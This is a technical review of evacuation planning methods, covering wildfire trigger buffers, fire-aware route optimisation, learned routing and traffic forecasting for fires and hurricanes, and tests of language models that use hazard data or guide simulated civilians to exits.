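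A change of wind during the fire is worse than a strong wind from the start. Suppose the fire is 10 km away, an hour short of the 8 km trigger, when a change of wind doubles the fire's speed. It will now arrive in 2.5 hours, but the town needs 4 to evacuate, so even an immediate order comes an hour and a half late. Officials can guard against this by setting the trigger for the strongest plausible wind, though more evacuations will then turn out to be unnecessary. They should also measure the trigger distance from whatever the fire will reach first. If the only road out passes 3 km closer to the fire than the houses are, the trigger should be 11 km from the houses.

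Because a fire can come from any side, planners draw a closed line around the community, called a trigger buffer. Larsen, Dennison and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating dynamic wildfire evacuation trigger buffers using the 2003 Cedar Fire*, computed such buffers in three steps:

1. Divide the map into 30-metre cells and calculate how fast fire would spread through each, given the wind, the vegetation and its moisture, and the slope.
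2. Link each cell to its eight neighbours, with the time the fire would take to travel between them.
3. Reverse the links and work outwards from the houses until the travel time equals the time people need.

The buffer extends farther upwind, because a fire with the wind behind it covers more ground in the same time. It also extends farther where there is fast-burning brush.

Larsen and colleagues tested the method on a neighbourhood of about 160 homes near Poway, California, with a single road out. The Cedar Fire reached it at about 6 a.m. on 26 October 2003. They drew buffers for one, two and three hours of warning from hourly wind forecasts, then compared each with where the fire was that many hours before it arrived. The one-hour buffer extended up to 126 metres beyond the fire front, and the three-hour buffer up to 1,400 metres. An order issued when the fire crossed a buffer's edge would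 therefore have given residents a little more time than modelled.

The buffers erred on the safe side partly by luck. The forecast for 3 a.m. gave winds of 45 to 55 km an hour, while the two nearest weather stations, 25 and 39 km away, measured 14.5 and 27. Overestimating the wind makes the buffer too large, and underestimating it by the same amount could have sent people out too late. The forecast wind also shifted to the northwest by 6 a.m., while the measured wind kept blowing from the east-northeast. Only the 3 a.m. position of the fire came from an official record. The researchers reconstructed the 4 a.m. and 5 a.m. positions with a second fire model, adjusting its wind until it matched the recorded position at 6 a.m. The 126 metres is therefore a difference between two models that use the same spread equations.

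The time people need to evacuate is as important as the speed of the fire. In *Wildland firefighter entrapment avoidance*, Fryer, Dennison and Cova drew buffers for firefighters leaving on foot, by fire engine or by bulldozer. They found that travel time affected the size of the buffer more than anything else they varied, including weather and vegetation. Earlier methods relied on an expert's judgement of the evacuation time. Li, Cova and Dennison (2019) instead linked a traffic simulation to the fire model, so congestion moves the trigger further out.

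The edge of a computed buffer is hard to describe over a radio. Li, Cova and Dennison (2017) searched online maps for features near the buffer around Julian, California, picked the most prominent ones, and calculated how much warning people would have when a fire reached each one. An official can then watch for the fire to cross a particular ridge or road.

Someone also has to act on a trigger. The Eaton Fire in Los Angeles started at about 6:18 p.m. on 7 January 2025, and most evacuation orders went out around midnight, according to *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*. Departures rose slowly until then. Areas that received their orders after midnight consistently had a smaller share of people who had left, although some residents of West Altadena seem to have left before any order because they could see the fire.

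### A plan that follows the fire

Trigger points determine when people should leave, but not which road they should take. *Evacuation Planning on Time-Expanded Networks with Integrated Wildfire Information* (Borgwardt, Crawford and colleagues, 2024) includes the fire's movement in the route calculation. The software downloads a road map from OpenStreetMap, a free map maintained by volunteers, and turns it into a time-expanded network with one-minute steps. The user supplies the area on fire in each minute. The software deletes every junction inside that area and reduces the capacity of nearby roads, then finds the maximum flow to safety. If some people have not reached safety when time runs out, it adds one minute and recalculates.

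The calculation represents the fire only as an area for each minute, so a flood forecast in the same format would also work. This is a good way to handle disaster type, because the user changes the closure data rather than a label. The rule for reducing capacity might also need to change, since water and smoke slow traffic differently.

Under that rule, a road keeps its full capacity as long as the fire would take at least as long to reach it as a car takes to drive along it. As the fire gets closer, capacity falls in proportion, and the software closes the road when capacity drops below 20%. The built-in fire model is a set of circles that grow by one metre a minute, so a road that takes five minutes to drive stays fully open until the flames are five metres away. Smoke and heat would stop drivers long before that. The Cedar Fire covered 1.6 km in the three hours before it reached the Poway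 homes, about nine metres a minute, and it was not moving especially fast at the time. Users can import a better fire model, but Borgwardt and colleagues recommend a simple one during an emergency because it runs faster.

The software computes a plan from the predicted fire and revises it when new information arrives. Suppose that ten minutes into an evacuation, officials learn that the fire will start to grow much faster in 15 minutes, and they need seven minutes to pass new instructions to crews. The new plan can take effect at minute 17, eight minutes before the fire speeds up. The software keeps everything that happened before minute 17, treats the positions of people on the road at that moment as new starting points and recalculates the rest. Drivers then have those eight minutes to turn away from a road before the fire's growth makes it dangerous.

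Borgwardt and colleagues tried this on three places.

| Place | People moved in the model | Time until all are out | Computing time, first plan | Computing time, revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyons, Colorado | 8,000 | 24 minutes | 7 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Paradise, California | 1,500 | 54 minutes | 71 seconds | 54 seconds |
| Alexandroupolis, Greece | 5,000 | 48 minutes | 108 seconds | 93 and 71 seconds |

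The plan for Alexandroupolis was revised twice. The first Paradise plan was also computed on the road map of all of Butte County, which took almost 15 minutes. Fire calculations, such as measuring the distance from every road to the flames in every minute, took about 13 of those minutes, and finding the routes took 33 seconds.

Only two of the three places Borgwardt and colleagues modeled have had historic deadly fires, Paradise and Alexandroupolis, though the abstract describes all three that way. They chose Lyons for its high fire danger and invented the fire there. For Paradise and for Alexandroupolis, where fires struck in 2023, they placed the model fire roughly where the real one had burned. For Paradise, they also aimed to match the growth of the Camp Fire.

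The study does not compare anything else with the real events, including the recommended roads with those that people used or that fire closed, or the clearance times with the real ones. Its clearance time of 54 minutes for 1,500 people cannot be compared with the real evacuation of Paradise, which had about 26,000 residents and took hours to evacuate. The model also assumes that a junction never reopens once fire has reached it, but the southbound roads out of Lahaina reopened during the fire there.

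The revisions have a similar weakness, because in each test officials get perfectly accurate information about the fire's new course minutes before it happens. A harder test would give officials only the maps and forecasts they had at each moment of the Camp Fire and then let the fire follow its recorded course. Borgwardt and colleagues leave for future work how the method performs with true historical fire data and whether a small change in the fire leads to only a small change in the plan. Their results show that the software is fast enough to revise a town's plan during a fire, but not that the revised routes would have been safer.

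### Old perimeters and wrong forecasts

Even a correct map of a fire goes out of date. For the area around Poway, the official record of the Cedar Fire has perimeters for 3, 6 and 10 a.m. If a fire moves 2 km an hour and the latest map is three hours old, a fire that appears to be 10 km away is 4 km away. Officials can correct for this by adding the age of the data to the time people need to evacuate. With a three-hour-old map, the 8 km trigger becomes 14 km, and with a 20-minute-old map it becomes 8.7 km.

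Satellites may shorten the delay. Matias and Brandt write that Google already maps the boundaries of active wildfires in 34 countries and shows them to drivers during navigation. Google is also working on FireSat, a group of satellites meant to detect fires as small as five metres across and update their images every 20 minutes.

Fire forecasts also depend on weather data of uneven quality. Chalgham and colleagues' tool uses hourly wind forecasts for up to 16 days ahead, at about 100 points across the map, and planners can replace these with local measurements. For the moisture of dead vegetation, it has only an analysis of past hours, so it uses the last value for future dates. For live vegetation, it uses monthly figures from 2016 to 2020. If the air dries out after the last reading, the modelled fire will spread too slowly and roads will appear to stay open too long.

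The tool then closes roads hour by hour as the modelled fire advances. It counts a car as safe if the car clears every section of its route before the fire gets there. Chalgham and colleagues simulated the Camp Fire with the recorded wind and one hour of warning, and found that 16% of people had evacuated safely when the fire reached the town. Responders had estimated 20%. The match is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, because the team used the same fire to set the tool's parameters, the 20% is also an estimate, and recorded wind has no forecast error.

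In the scenario with four hours of warning instead of one, the safe share rose above 88%. When the team closed Honey Run Road, a canyon road in the path of the fire, and sent its traffic along a road further from the flames, the share rose by only about 1.5 percentage points. If these results are even roughly right, hazard data help much more by getting people to leave earlier than by improving the choice of road.

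The effect of an error in forecast flood depth depends on how fast the water rises. About 30 cm of moving water can carry away a small car. If water over a road rises 10 cm an hour and the forecast depth is 10 cm too low, the road closes an hour earlier than planned. If the water rises a metre an hour, the same error means the road closes only six minutes early. Accurate depth maps are therefore important in a slow river flood, while in a flash flood it matters more that the data arrive quickly.

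Reports of road closures can be wrong or late as well. *Enhanced forest fire evacuation planning using real-time sensor and GPS algorithm* (Sharma, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposes using a network of fire sensors to remove a road from the map as soon as fire affects it, and location data from residents' phones to adjust the capacity of the other roads. Because the sensors detect only fire that has already arrived, a driver may be halfway down the road when it closes. Another problem is that the published formula adds the phone data to a road's original capacity, so the software will send even more cars to a crowded road unless the phone value there is negative.

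Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, treat each report as evidence about a road whose true state is unknown. Suppose a road has a 10% chance of being blocked and reports about it are right 80% of the time. One report of a blockage raises the chance to 31%, and a second, independent report raises it to 64%. The first report triples the risk, so software shouldn't ignore it, but closing the road at that point would usually be a mistake because most such reports are false alarms. In simulations on the highways of eastern Massachusetts, updating estimates of road conditions and drivers' responses to advice during the evacuation lowered a combined measure of travel time and people left behind, even when the starting estimates were biased.

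No method of updating can make up for having little data on rare events. Falconer reports a warning from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, that this limited data can hinder AI forecasts of extreme wildfires, which often force the largest evacuations.

### Forecasting without the weather

Running the same system on the same evacuation with and without hazard data would directly measure what the data contribute. Rafi and Hasan (2026), in *A Graph Learning Approach for Network-Wide Real-Time Traffic Flow Prediction*, tested their system only without them. They trained a traffic model on Los Angeles freeway data from October to December 2024, then used it to predict traffic during the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025. They left out fire perimeters, road closures and evacuation orders because such data may be incomplete, late or missing in a real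 fire. The model's predictions for the next one to six hours accounted for 96% of the variation in traffic volume. Much of that variation is probably the ordinary difference between busy and quiet freeways and between day and night, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model predicted traffic on the few roads nearest the fires.

Their hurricane study tested the effect of removing parts of the model's design, but not the storm data. The program that hid one input at a time ranked the inputs without measuring how much each improved accuracy. None of the inputs was wind or rain, and Rafi and Hasan acknowledge that the model has limited ability to adapt to live weather or sudden road closures. Storm data might help most in predicting traffic peaks several hours ahead. *Evacuation Traffic Prediction for Dynamic Transportation Networks over Multiple Hurricanes* (2026) reports that its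 model's long-range forecasts sometimes underestimated the peak on Interstate 75 during Hurricane Milton.

Traffic forecasts may not need weather data, because recent traffic already reflects the hazard. When an evacuation order or a column of smoke makes people drive away, road sensors count their cars. A route recommendation also has to predict which roads will stay safe, and traffic counts are a poor guide to that because a sensor can give the same low reading on a road nobody needs and on one the fire is about to cross.

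## How do learned systems choose routes or forecast evacuation traffic?

An optimiser works out each plan from scratch, whereas a learned system does most of its computing while training on many examples and can then respond to a new situation in a fraction of a second. Apart from language-model assistants, learned systems either choose routes or forecast how many people will travel or how much traffic a road will carry.

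Researchers usually test only the traffic forecasts on real evacuations, where they can compare predictions with the traffic recorded by road sensors and phones. Developers use simulation to score systems that choose routes, because records of a real evacuation can't show how much smoke a person would have breathed on a different staircase.

### Trial and error in a burning building

Many learned route choosers use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error against a numerical reward. Researchers at NIST and elsewhere developed one of them, Safe Step, with dynamic exit signs in mind. NIST announced it in June 2026 in *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires One Safe Step*, and *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations* (Fang, Tam and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

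Reinforcement learning divides a task into states, actions and rewards. In a building fire, the state is the situation at one moment, such as where a person is standing and how hot and smoky the corridors are. An action is a move to a neighbouring spot. After each move, the program receives a reward, a number that is higher for better moves. Safe Step bases its reward on the toxic gas a person would breathe on the way.

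Q-learning, the variant that Safe Step uses, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for each action $a$ in each state $s$. This is the total reward that will follow if the person takes that action and then makes the best available moves to an exit. During training, the program tries a move, receives the reward $r$, arrives in a new state $s'$, and shifts its estimate towards

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

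The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the reward for each step is minus the dose of gas it adds, as a fraction of the incapacitating dose. If the last step to an exit adds 0.01, its value is −0.01. A step that adds 0.02 and leads to that last step has a value of −0.03. Over many simulated escapes, the values spread backwards from the exits through the whole floor, and the best route from any spot follows the highest-valued move at each step.

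A table of these values would be enough for a small building where nothing changes. When heat and smoke change from second to second, there are too many states to list, so Safe Step uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the values, even for states that did not occur in training.

A network that starts with random moves may take a long time to find an exit. *Deep Q-Learning with Q-Matrix Transfer Learning for Novel Fire Evacuation Environment* (2019) dealt with this by first teaching the network the shortest paths through the building, then adding spreading fire, bottlenecks and uncertainty to the training. The study described its simulated building as the first fire evacuation environment for training such programs.

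### Adding up the smoke

Safe Step measures danger by the fractional effective dose (FED), the toxic exposure a person has accumulated, as a fraction of the dose that incapacitates. For a single gas, a simple version is

$$\text{FED} = \sum_k \frac{C_k\,\Delta t}{D}$$

where $C_k$ is the concentration around the person during time step $k$, $\Delta t$ is the length of the step, and $D$ is the incapacitating dose, measured as concentration multiplied by time. With several gases, the fractions add up. When the total reaches 1, a typical person can no longer escape without help.

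The concentration depends on both place and time, so a corridor that is harmless now can be deadly a minute later. Suppose an office worker is 30 seconds from an exit past the burning room and 60 seconds from another in the opposite direction. On the near route, the air currently adds 0.001 to the FED each second, and this rate doubles at the end of every ten seconds. On the far route, the rate stays at 0.0008. A program that uses only current conditions would choose the near exit, calculating an FED of 0.03 for that route and 0.048 for the other. The worker would actually accumulate 0.07 on the near route. Someone who left 20 seconds later would accumulate 0.28, almost six times the dose on the far route.

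Safe Step trains on the building's layout and on data from a NIST fire simulator. During a real emergency, it would update its advice from live sensor readings, so it does not need to simulate the fire.

Fang and colleagues compared Safe Step with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. In one test case, people on Safe Step's routes had about 62% less FED exposure. In another, Safe Step found a usable route where the model based on Dijkstra's algorithm failed. On a more complex floor plan, Safe Step's paths from arbitrary starting positions also had lower FED. These exposures were calculated, not measured in a fire.

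The 62% measures the benefit of looking ahead as well as the benefit of learning. Shortest-path algorithms can use forecasts, as Borgwardt and colleagues' wildfire planner does with a predicted fire, although NIST describes traditional ones as depending entirely on current conditions. Because FED adds up step by step, an ordinary shortest-path search on a time-expanded network could find the route with the lowest dose for any simulated fire. Given the same simulation and time steps, Safe Step could at best match it. Its real advantage would be in a live fire, where it has to choose from sensor readings without a forecast. The comparison with Dijkstra's algorithm doesn't isolate that advantage.

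The current version of Safe Step handles only a single storey and does not model interactions among evacuees. If it sent a whole floor to the same safe exit, a queue at the door could keep people in the smoke longer than the system calculated. The researchers plan a multi-storey version, and one that models each occupant as a separate agent so that it can spread people among the exits and keep access points free for firefighters. They estimate that technologies like Safe Step could start to appear in five to ten years. Widespread adoption would depend on regulatory approval, reliability testing and integration with existing safety systems.

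### Planning bus rounds in San Francisco

Reinforcement learning can also plan routes for vehicles that collect people. *GREAT-EER* (Lischka and Kulcsár, 2026) considers a fleet of buses that has a fixed time, such as an hour, to bring people to a safe place. Each bus can make several rounds but must be back before time runs out. Some people will wait only until a certain time. Lischka and Kulcsár assume that anyone the buses miss drives out, so the aim is to collect as many people as possible.

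The program plans one bus at a time. Its state consists of the stops already served, the bus's location, the number of people on board, the time used and the number of buses left to plan. It can send the bus to any stop that fits the remaining seats and time, or back to the safe place. The reward, given at the end, is the number of people collected.

The program chooses each stop with a graph network, a neural network that passes information along the links of a map. The network stores information on the links rather than at the stops, because one-way streets can make the drive from A to B longer than the drive back. Lischka and Kulcsár trained it for about eight hours on 25,000 random evacuations in San Francisco. They calculated travel times from road lengths and speed limits, and used about 25,000 recorded Uber trips to estimate where people are likely to be.

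They compared it with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, and with a greedy rule that always sends the vehicle to the stop with the most people per minute of travel. The table shows the percentage of people collected.

| Test | Learned planner | Greedy rule | Gurobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 stops, one 20-seat bus, 30 minutes | 55.6 | 44.3 | 56.8 |
| 20 stops, two 40-seat buses, 30 minutes | 93.2 | 85.6 | 93.4 |
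| 100 stops, three 50-seat buses, 90 minutes (a single example) | 94.4 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| 100 stops and a blocked zone, one 50-seat bus, 30 minutes | 33.0 | 24.6 | not tested |
| 100 stops and a blocked zone, two 50-seat buses, one hour | 83.7 | 72.2 | not tested |
| 200 stops, three 50-seat buses, 30 minutes | 43.0 | 35.7 | not tested |

On the small problems, Gurobi did slightly better but had up to 30 minutes for each one, while the learned planner solved ten in about 0.4 seconds. On the 100-stop example, Gurobi was still behind the learned planner after 24 hours, but it reached 95.1% in ten minutes when it started from the learned plan. Emergency planners with a little time could therefore use the learned planner for a quick plan and Gurobi to improve it.

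Lischka and Kulcsár also used the planner to work out how many buses a city would need, and found that adding vehicles helped more than adding seats. In half an hour, one 60-seat bus collected 33% of people, while two 30-seat buses collected 45%.

The blocked-zone test removed every road inside a circle around a random point and recalculated the travel times. The learned planner still outperformed the greedy rule, although it had never trained on maps with blocked zones. But it received the new travel times before planning, and the zone did not grow. The test also had no Gurobi result for comparison, so it doesn't show how far the plans were from the best possible.

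In a separate test, conditions changed during the evacuation, which used one 50-seat bus and had a one-hour limit. Travel times varied, mostly by no more than 10%, and a fifth of the stops turned out to be empty because people had already left by car. Of 100 plans fixed in advance, 15 ran over the time limit. Less thoroughly optimised plans failed in nine cases, probably because they left more slack. A version of the planner that chose each stop on the way never ran over and collected about as many people as the fixed plans that succeeded. These results strongly support deciding on the way, but a 10% variation is tiny compared with the delays that drivers faced ahead of Hurricane Floyd.

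The model also leaves out congestion and the time people need to board. At an average of three people per stop, a 50-seat bus fills up after about 17 stops. One minute of boarding at each stop would use 17 minutes of the hour.

Because the reward is based on the number of people collected, the planner collects a larger share of people near the safe place than of those far away. Lischka and Kulcsár suggest that a later version could give priority to vulnerable people, which would mean changing the reward.

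In *Routing algorithms as tools for integrating social distancing with emergency evacuation*, Tsai, Rastogi and colleagues (2021) tested learned pickup routes for residents on a special needs registry, using New Orleans's hurricane plan as the model. They compared these routes with a simple rule called the sweep algorithm, which fills each vehicle before sending it back. The learned routes ranged from 40% faster to 75% slower. They were faster in 55 of 96 scenarios, but they never met a 24-hour or 42-hour limit that the simple rule missed. In one scenario, only the simple rule met the 42-hour limit.

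The learned routes performed worse than the routes they were compared with when the vehicle returned before it was full and so made more trips. The extra trips hardly mattered when the rescue centre was nearby, but they took much longer when each included up to two hours of extra driving. Routes that are efficient within a neighbourhood may be poor for evacuating people to a distant shelter.

### Forecasting trips during the Kincade Fire

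*Situational-aware multi-graph convolutional recurrent network (SA-MGCRN) for travel demand forecasting during wildfires* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a model that forecasts how many trips will start in each census tract, a small statistical area, in the next hour. The researchers tested it on data from the Kincade Fire, which started in Sonoma County, California, on 23 October 2019 and led to the largest evacuation in the county's history. They used phone location data to estimate the number of trips, including ordinary trips as well as evacuations.

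The inputs include earlier trips, the weather, evacuation orders and warnings, the distance to the fire, whether it is a weekend, and how many phone users are still active in the area. A graph network links tracts with similar housing, fire risk and residents, so the forecast for one tract can use the history of another. A recurrent network, which processes data in sequence, then models the changes from hour to hour.

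At the end of each day, Zhang and colleagues retrained their model on the data available so far and used it to forecast the next day. Its forecasts were off by 77.3 trips on average, compared with a mean of about 188 trips per tract per hour. Forecasts based on the historical average were off by 94.5. A random forest, an older machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, was off by 83.9, so it achieved most of the new model's improvement over the historical average. When the phone data arrived 48 hours late, the new model's error rose to 85.9, worse than the random forest's error without a delay.

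This was a fair test of forecasting because the model never trained on the day it predicted. But it did train on earlier days of the Kincade Fire, so the results don't show how well it would predict the first day of another fire.

In one tract that the study plots, the model missed the highest traffic peak, at 5 a.m. on 27 October, when officials issued the largest evacuation order, which covered 186,651 people. The first mandatory order had gone out only the morning before, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model had not yet seen enough wildfire data. Its errors fell as it retrained.

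They also measured what hazard data contribute by removing one input at a time. The average error rose by 0.9% without the weather, 1.6% without the distance to the fire, 2.6% without evacuation orders and warnings, and 3.0% without the weekend indicator. These effects are small, but they are averages over two weeks and a whole county. Hazard data may matter more in the few hours when an area empties.

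### Forecasting highway traffic before a hurricane

Hurricanes give forecasters more past events to learn from. Rafi and Hasan's model uses the last six hours of traffic on five major Florida highways to predict the next six. It represents the highways as two graphs of road sensors, one linked by distance and the other by current travel time. When traffic between two sensors slows, they become farther apart in the second graph. The model learns how much weight to give each graph at each sensor.

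The main test was on Hurricane Milton, using data from 7 and 8 October 2024. Rafi and Hasan call it an unseen storm and say that the training data came from past hurricanes. Their dataset also contains eight other days around Milton, and they don't say whether they excluded these from training. The test on Hurricane Ian, which struck in 2022, is clearer because they trained a separate model only on the six storms in their dataset from 2016 to 2021. The table gives the average percentage error in both tests.

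| Storm and road | One hour ahead | Six hours ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Milton, all five highways | 17.9% | 31.7% |
| Milton, Interstate 75 | 21.8% | 34.7% |
| Ian, all five highways | 21.1% | 42.3% |
| Ian, Interstate 75 | 18.5% | 46.5% |

The study reports 95% accuracy for Hurricane Milton one hour ahead. This figure matches the share of the variation in traffic that the predictions account for. Ordinary differences between roads inflate that measure, as in the same researchers' Los Angeles study. The percentage errors look worse, but they overstate the model's errors because a miss of 20 cars is a large percentage on a nearly empty road. The predictions were off by about 190 vehicles an hour at one hour ahead and 338 at six, against an average flow of 1,838.

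A simpler model that used only the travel-time graph did as well as the new model when forecasting one hour ahead. At six hours, the new model's root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 13% lower than that of the best simpler model. Longer forecasts are more useful because officials need time to set up contraflow. The models it was compared with were all neural networks too. A comparison with a naive forecast, such as the traffic at the same hour on the previous day, would show how much the networks contribute.

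Neither test covers a different road system. Rafi and Hasan claim that the model can forecast traffic for any future Florida hurricane without retraining, but they have evaluated it only in Florida and expect that it would need to be adapted for other regions. The forecasts also reflect how drivers behaved under past traffic management. If officials opened extra lanes because of a forecast, they would change the traffic it predicted.

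### Emergencies unlike the training data

A neural network returns an answer for any input, including an emergency that differs from its training data. That answer comes just as fast and in the same format as any other, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

Sometimes the readings are outside the range that training covered, as when Sonoma County ordered more than 180,000 people out at once. It is harder to handle readings that resemble the training data but have a different cause. In a building, the network might have learned to send people west when a certain corridor sensor gets hot, because the simulated fires all heated that sensor from the east. If a real fire starts in a storeroom to the west and someone has propped its door open, the same sensor may heat up first, and the sign will point towards the fire.

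A shortest-path program gives a usable route even in a fire unlike any before it, as long as its map of blocked corridors is correct and stays correct. If the map is wrong, the route may be wrong too. A learned policy also depends on correct readings, but it can choose a bad route even when every reading is correct.

Developers can make the training data more varied. Lischka and Kulcsár varied the number of buses, the seats and the time limit during training, and stretched or shrank the travel times by up to half. This may be one reason the planner coped with 200 stops after training on 100. They also set the probability of any move that would break the seat or time limits to zero, so the planner can't choose one, however unusual the problem. If the travel times are wrong, though, a move that passes this check can still break the time limit.

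Retraining during the emergency, as in the Kincade test, works only if the emergency lasts long enough. In Paradise, a model that retrained at the end of each day would have had no data from the evacuation until it was over.

### Rules that an inspector can trace

Critics of learned routing object that nobody can explain why it gave a particular instruction. *A Hybrid Sensor-Fusion and Graph-Based Routing Model* (2026) argues that most AI methods for evacuation planning adapt to the fire at the expense of interpretability and traceability. After a death, an investigator would want to know why an exit sign pointed left, but in a network like Lischka and Kulcsár's, that decision depends on about 1.4 million parameters.

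The study proposes a system that uses no training. It combines readings of temperature, smoke, carbon dioxide and crowding into one weighted risk score, with a margin that keeps a location's status from flipping when readings hover near a threshold. A formula then gives each passage a penalty, and the software looks for routes with low penalties. It also adds a "virtual load" to routes it has already assigned, which steers later evacuees to other exits. People chose every weight and threshold, so an inspector can trace each instruction back to the readings that caused it.

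The study tested the system in 13 simulated scenarios in four real buildings. Coordinating the evacuees made the time at which the last person got out much more predictable, with a standard deviation 2.7 to 4.9 times smaller than without coordination. The average evacuation took about as long, or at most 9% longer. The study concludes that such a system can adapt as well as learned ones, but these figures compare it with an uncoordinated algorithm, not a learned policy.

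This system kept people out of fire and smoke except when the fire spread faster than the sensors' classification interval. Even a rule that an inspector can read may send people into a corridor that is about to fill with smoke. Defenders of learned routing can point to this failure, because Safe Step learns to anticipate smoke that has not yet arrived and so should help in such fires.

The obscurity of a network's reasoning matters little when someone can check its advice before people act on it. A dispatcher can read a bus plan, confirm that no route crosses the closed area and compare the number of people it collects with that of a rival plan. Nobody has time to check an exit sign while people are running towards it, so the case for explicit rules is much stronger for exit signs.

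A system can also use learning only for the forecast. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Deep Learning-based Approach for Unsafe Area Prediction in Building Fire Evacuation*, trained a network to predict from a sequence of temperature readings which parts of a floor will become unsafe. A separate route planner can then avoid those areas and set the exit signs. A wrong forecast could still send people the wrong way, but it would be recorded as a map of the floor that investigators could compare with where the fire went.

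## Can language models guide people out of danger?

A language model is a neural network that learns mainly from text. In an evacuation system, it can answer questions in ordinary words, translate instructions and turn a fire bulletin into advice for one household. Some models can also read maps and photographs. But a language model can't tell which roads are currently open unless other software supplies that information. Test results so far suggest that it should leave route calculation to other software too.

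Suppose a resident of the 100-car town writes, in Spanish, that her car is at the garage and her father uses a wheelchair, and asks whether they can still leave by road A. A language model can work out that the family needs a ride, which a map app would miss. But predicting whether fire will cut road A requires a fire forecast, and how many cars should use the road depends on where everyone else is going. Without this information, the model can still write a fluent answer that recommends road A.

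*CrisisChat*, a flood prototype from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, is a chatbot built around an optimisation program. The program uses flood predictions and demographic data to estimate where people will go, then picks a shelter for each user by weighing travel distance against predicted crowding. The chatbot handles the conversation. The team is still looking for funding to develop the prototype further.

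### Giving a model live hazard data

Supplying a model with data, documents or tools at the moment it answers is known as grounding. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering LLM Agents with Geospatial Awareness*, built a system that does this for wildfires in four steps:

1. Take the day's satellite fire detections, group those that are close together and draw an outline around each group.
2. Query a geographic database for the population, vegetation, terrain and weather inside each outline, and for the nearest fire stations.
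3. Write the results as a short text with fixed fields and units, marking missing values "NA".
4. Add similar days from past fires, ask the model for an answer in a fixed format, and reject answers with wrong units or impossible numbers.

A feed of road closures could go through the same steps, as long as the model treats "NA" as "unknown", not "open". Chen and colleagues used the system to forecast daily staffing and costs for five large California fires of 2020. Language models had the lowest errors throughout, but they were compared only with a physical formula and a small neural network.

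*AI4Fire* (Zhao, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) makes a harder comparison. It tests six models on five wildfire tasks, with and without one piece of supporting data, and scores simple rules on the same questions. Four of the models are proprietary (Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra), and two are open-weight models, which anyone can download (Qwen3-VL and Llama 4 Maverick). The table gives the range from the worst model to the best.

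| Task and measure | Supporting data | Without it | With it | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a fire database (share correct) | Tool that queries the database | 0–16% | 88.5–100% | 14.1%, always giving the same answer |
| Smoke in camera images (share of smoky images found) | Earlier image without smoke | 50.9–64.3% | 55.4–74.1% | 92.0%, detecting changes between images |
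| Questions about aerial images (share correct) | Temperature summary | 53.4–65.0% | 54.4–65.7% | 62.7%, giving the most common answer |
| Fire danger (average precision, higher is better) | Monthly averages | 0.485–0.697 | 0.515–0.682 | 0.654, ranking by temperature |
| Next day's staffing (relative error, lower is better) | Similar past days | 0.157–0.193 | 0.170–0.248 | 0.146, repeating today's number |

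None of the five tasks requires a model to recommend a route. The database task comes closest, because an evacuation assistant would have to look up closures in a similar way. Reading smoke and aerial images could help locate the fire, and forecasting fire danger could help predict which areas to avoid. Staffing forecasts have little to do with routes.

Supporting data helped most when it contained the answer, as with the database tool. With that tool, the four proprietary models answered at least 99% of the questions correctly. The two open-weight models failed 35 times, and in 30 of those they had guessed the wrong date format in their query. A similar mistake in a search for road closures might return an empty list, as if no roads were closed.

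The simple rules were hard to beat. No model forecast staffing better than a rule that repeated today's number, and giving the models past examples made five of the six worse. Only two models beat the temperature rule for fire danger, and a small classifier trained for the task scored 0.851, well above every model. The smoke comparison understates how well the models did, because the change detector also raised false alarms on 42.9% of clear images. When Zhao and colleagues matched the time gaps between images, the detector did little better than chance and every model beat it.

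The researchers gave the models no worked examples and kept the default reasoning settings, so better prompts might raise the scores. Rephrasing the fire-danger question changed the ranking of the models and cut Llama 4 Maverick's score by 0.136.

Grounding a language model in data also passes on errors in that data. Zhao and colleagues found 67 aerial images of fire in which the recorded maximum temperature was capped at 187.4°C. The dataset's threshold for fire was 200°C, so its labels classed the images as smouldering or free of fire. Routing software that relied on such labels could send people through a burning area.

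### When the model chooses the route

Gonella, Menini and Guerini (2026), in *Guide Me Out*, tested a language model as the guide, with no routing software behind it. Their simulated towns consist of numbered points joined by paths. Three civilians and 12 threats start at different points, and then the simulation repeats the same turn:

1. The operator, a model that reads images, receives a view of the whole map and writes a message.
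2. Each civilian, also played by a model, reads the message, receives a view of its immediate surroundings and picks a neighbouring point.
3. The civilians and any moving threats all move at once.

A civilian who reaches an exit is saved, and one who touches a threat fails. Anyone still on the map after 20 turns counts as a timeout.

The researchers used nine maps. The three easy maps had three exits each, the three medium maps had one exit each, and the three hard maps had one exit each plus a river with only a few bridges. They did 100 runs for each map and condition, using 50 starting positions twice each. They compared individual messages, sent to each civilian every turn, with broadcasts sent to everyone every one, three or five turns. The threats either stayed put or had a 30% chance of moving each turn. The operator received a map image, a text list of connected points, or both.

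The main tests used two fairly small open-weight models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-VL 30B. The table shows results for one map at each difficulty level, with map images as input, short individual messages, broadcasts every three turns, and Qwen playing the civilians.

| Operator | Threats | Messages | Saved | Failed | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Fixed | Individual | 50.2% | 10.3% | 39.4% |
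| Gemma | Fixed | Broadcast | 25.2% | 46.7% | 28.1% |
| Gemma | Moving | Individual | 28.1% | 48.7% | 23.2% |
| Gemma | Moving | Broadcast | 16.2% | 74.0% | 9.8% |
| Qwen | Fixed | Individual | 36.2% | 8.9% | 54.9% |
| Qwen | Fixed | Broadcast | 35.6% | 37.7% | 26.8% |
| Qwen | Moving | Individual | 23.2% | 45.4% | 31.3% |
| Qwen | Moving | Broadcast | 21.0% | 73.0% | 6.0% |

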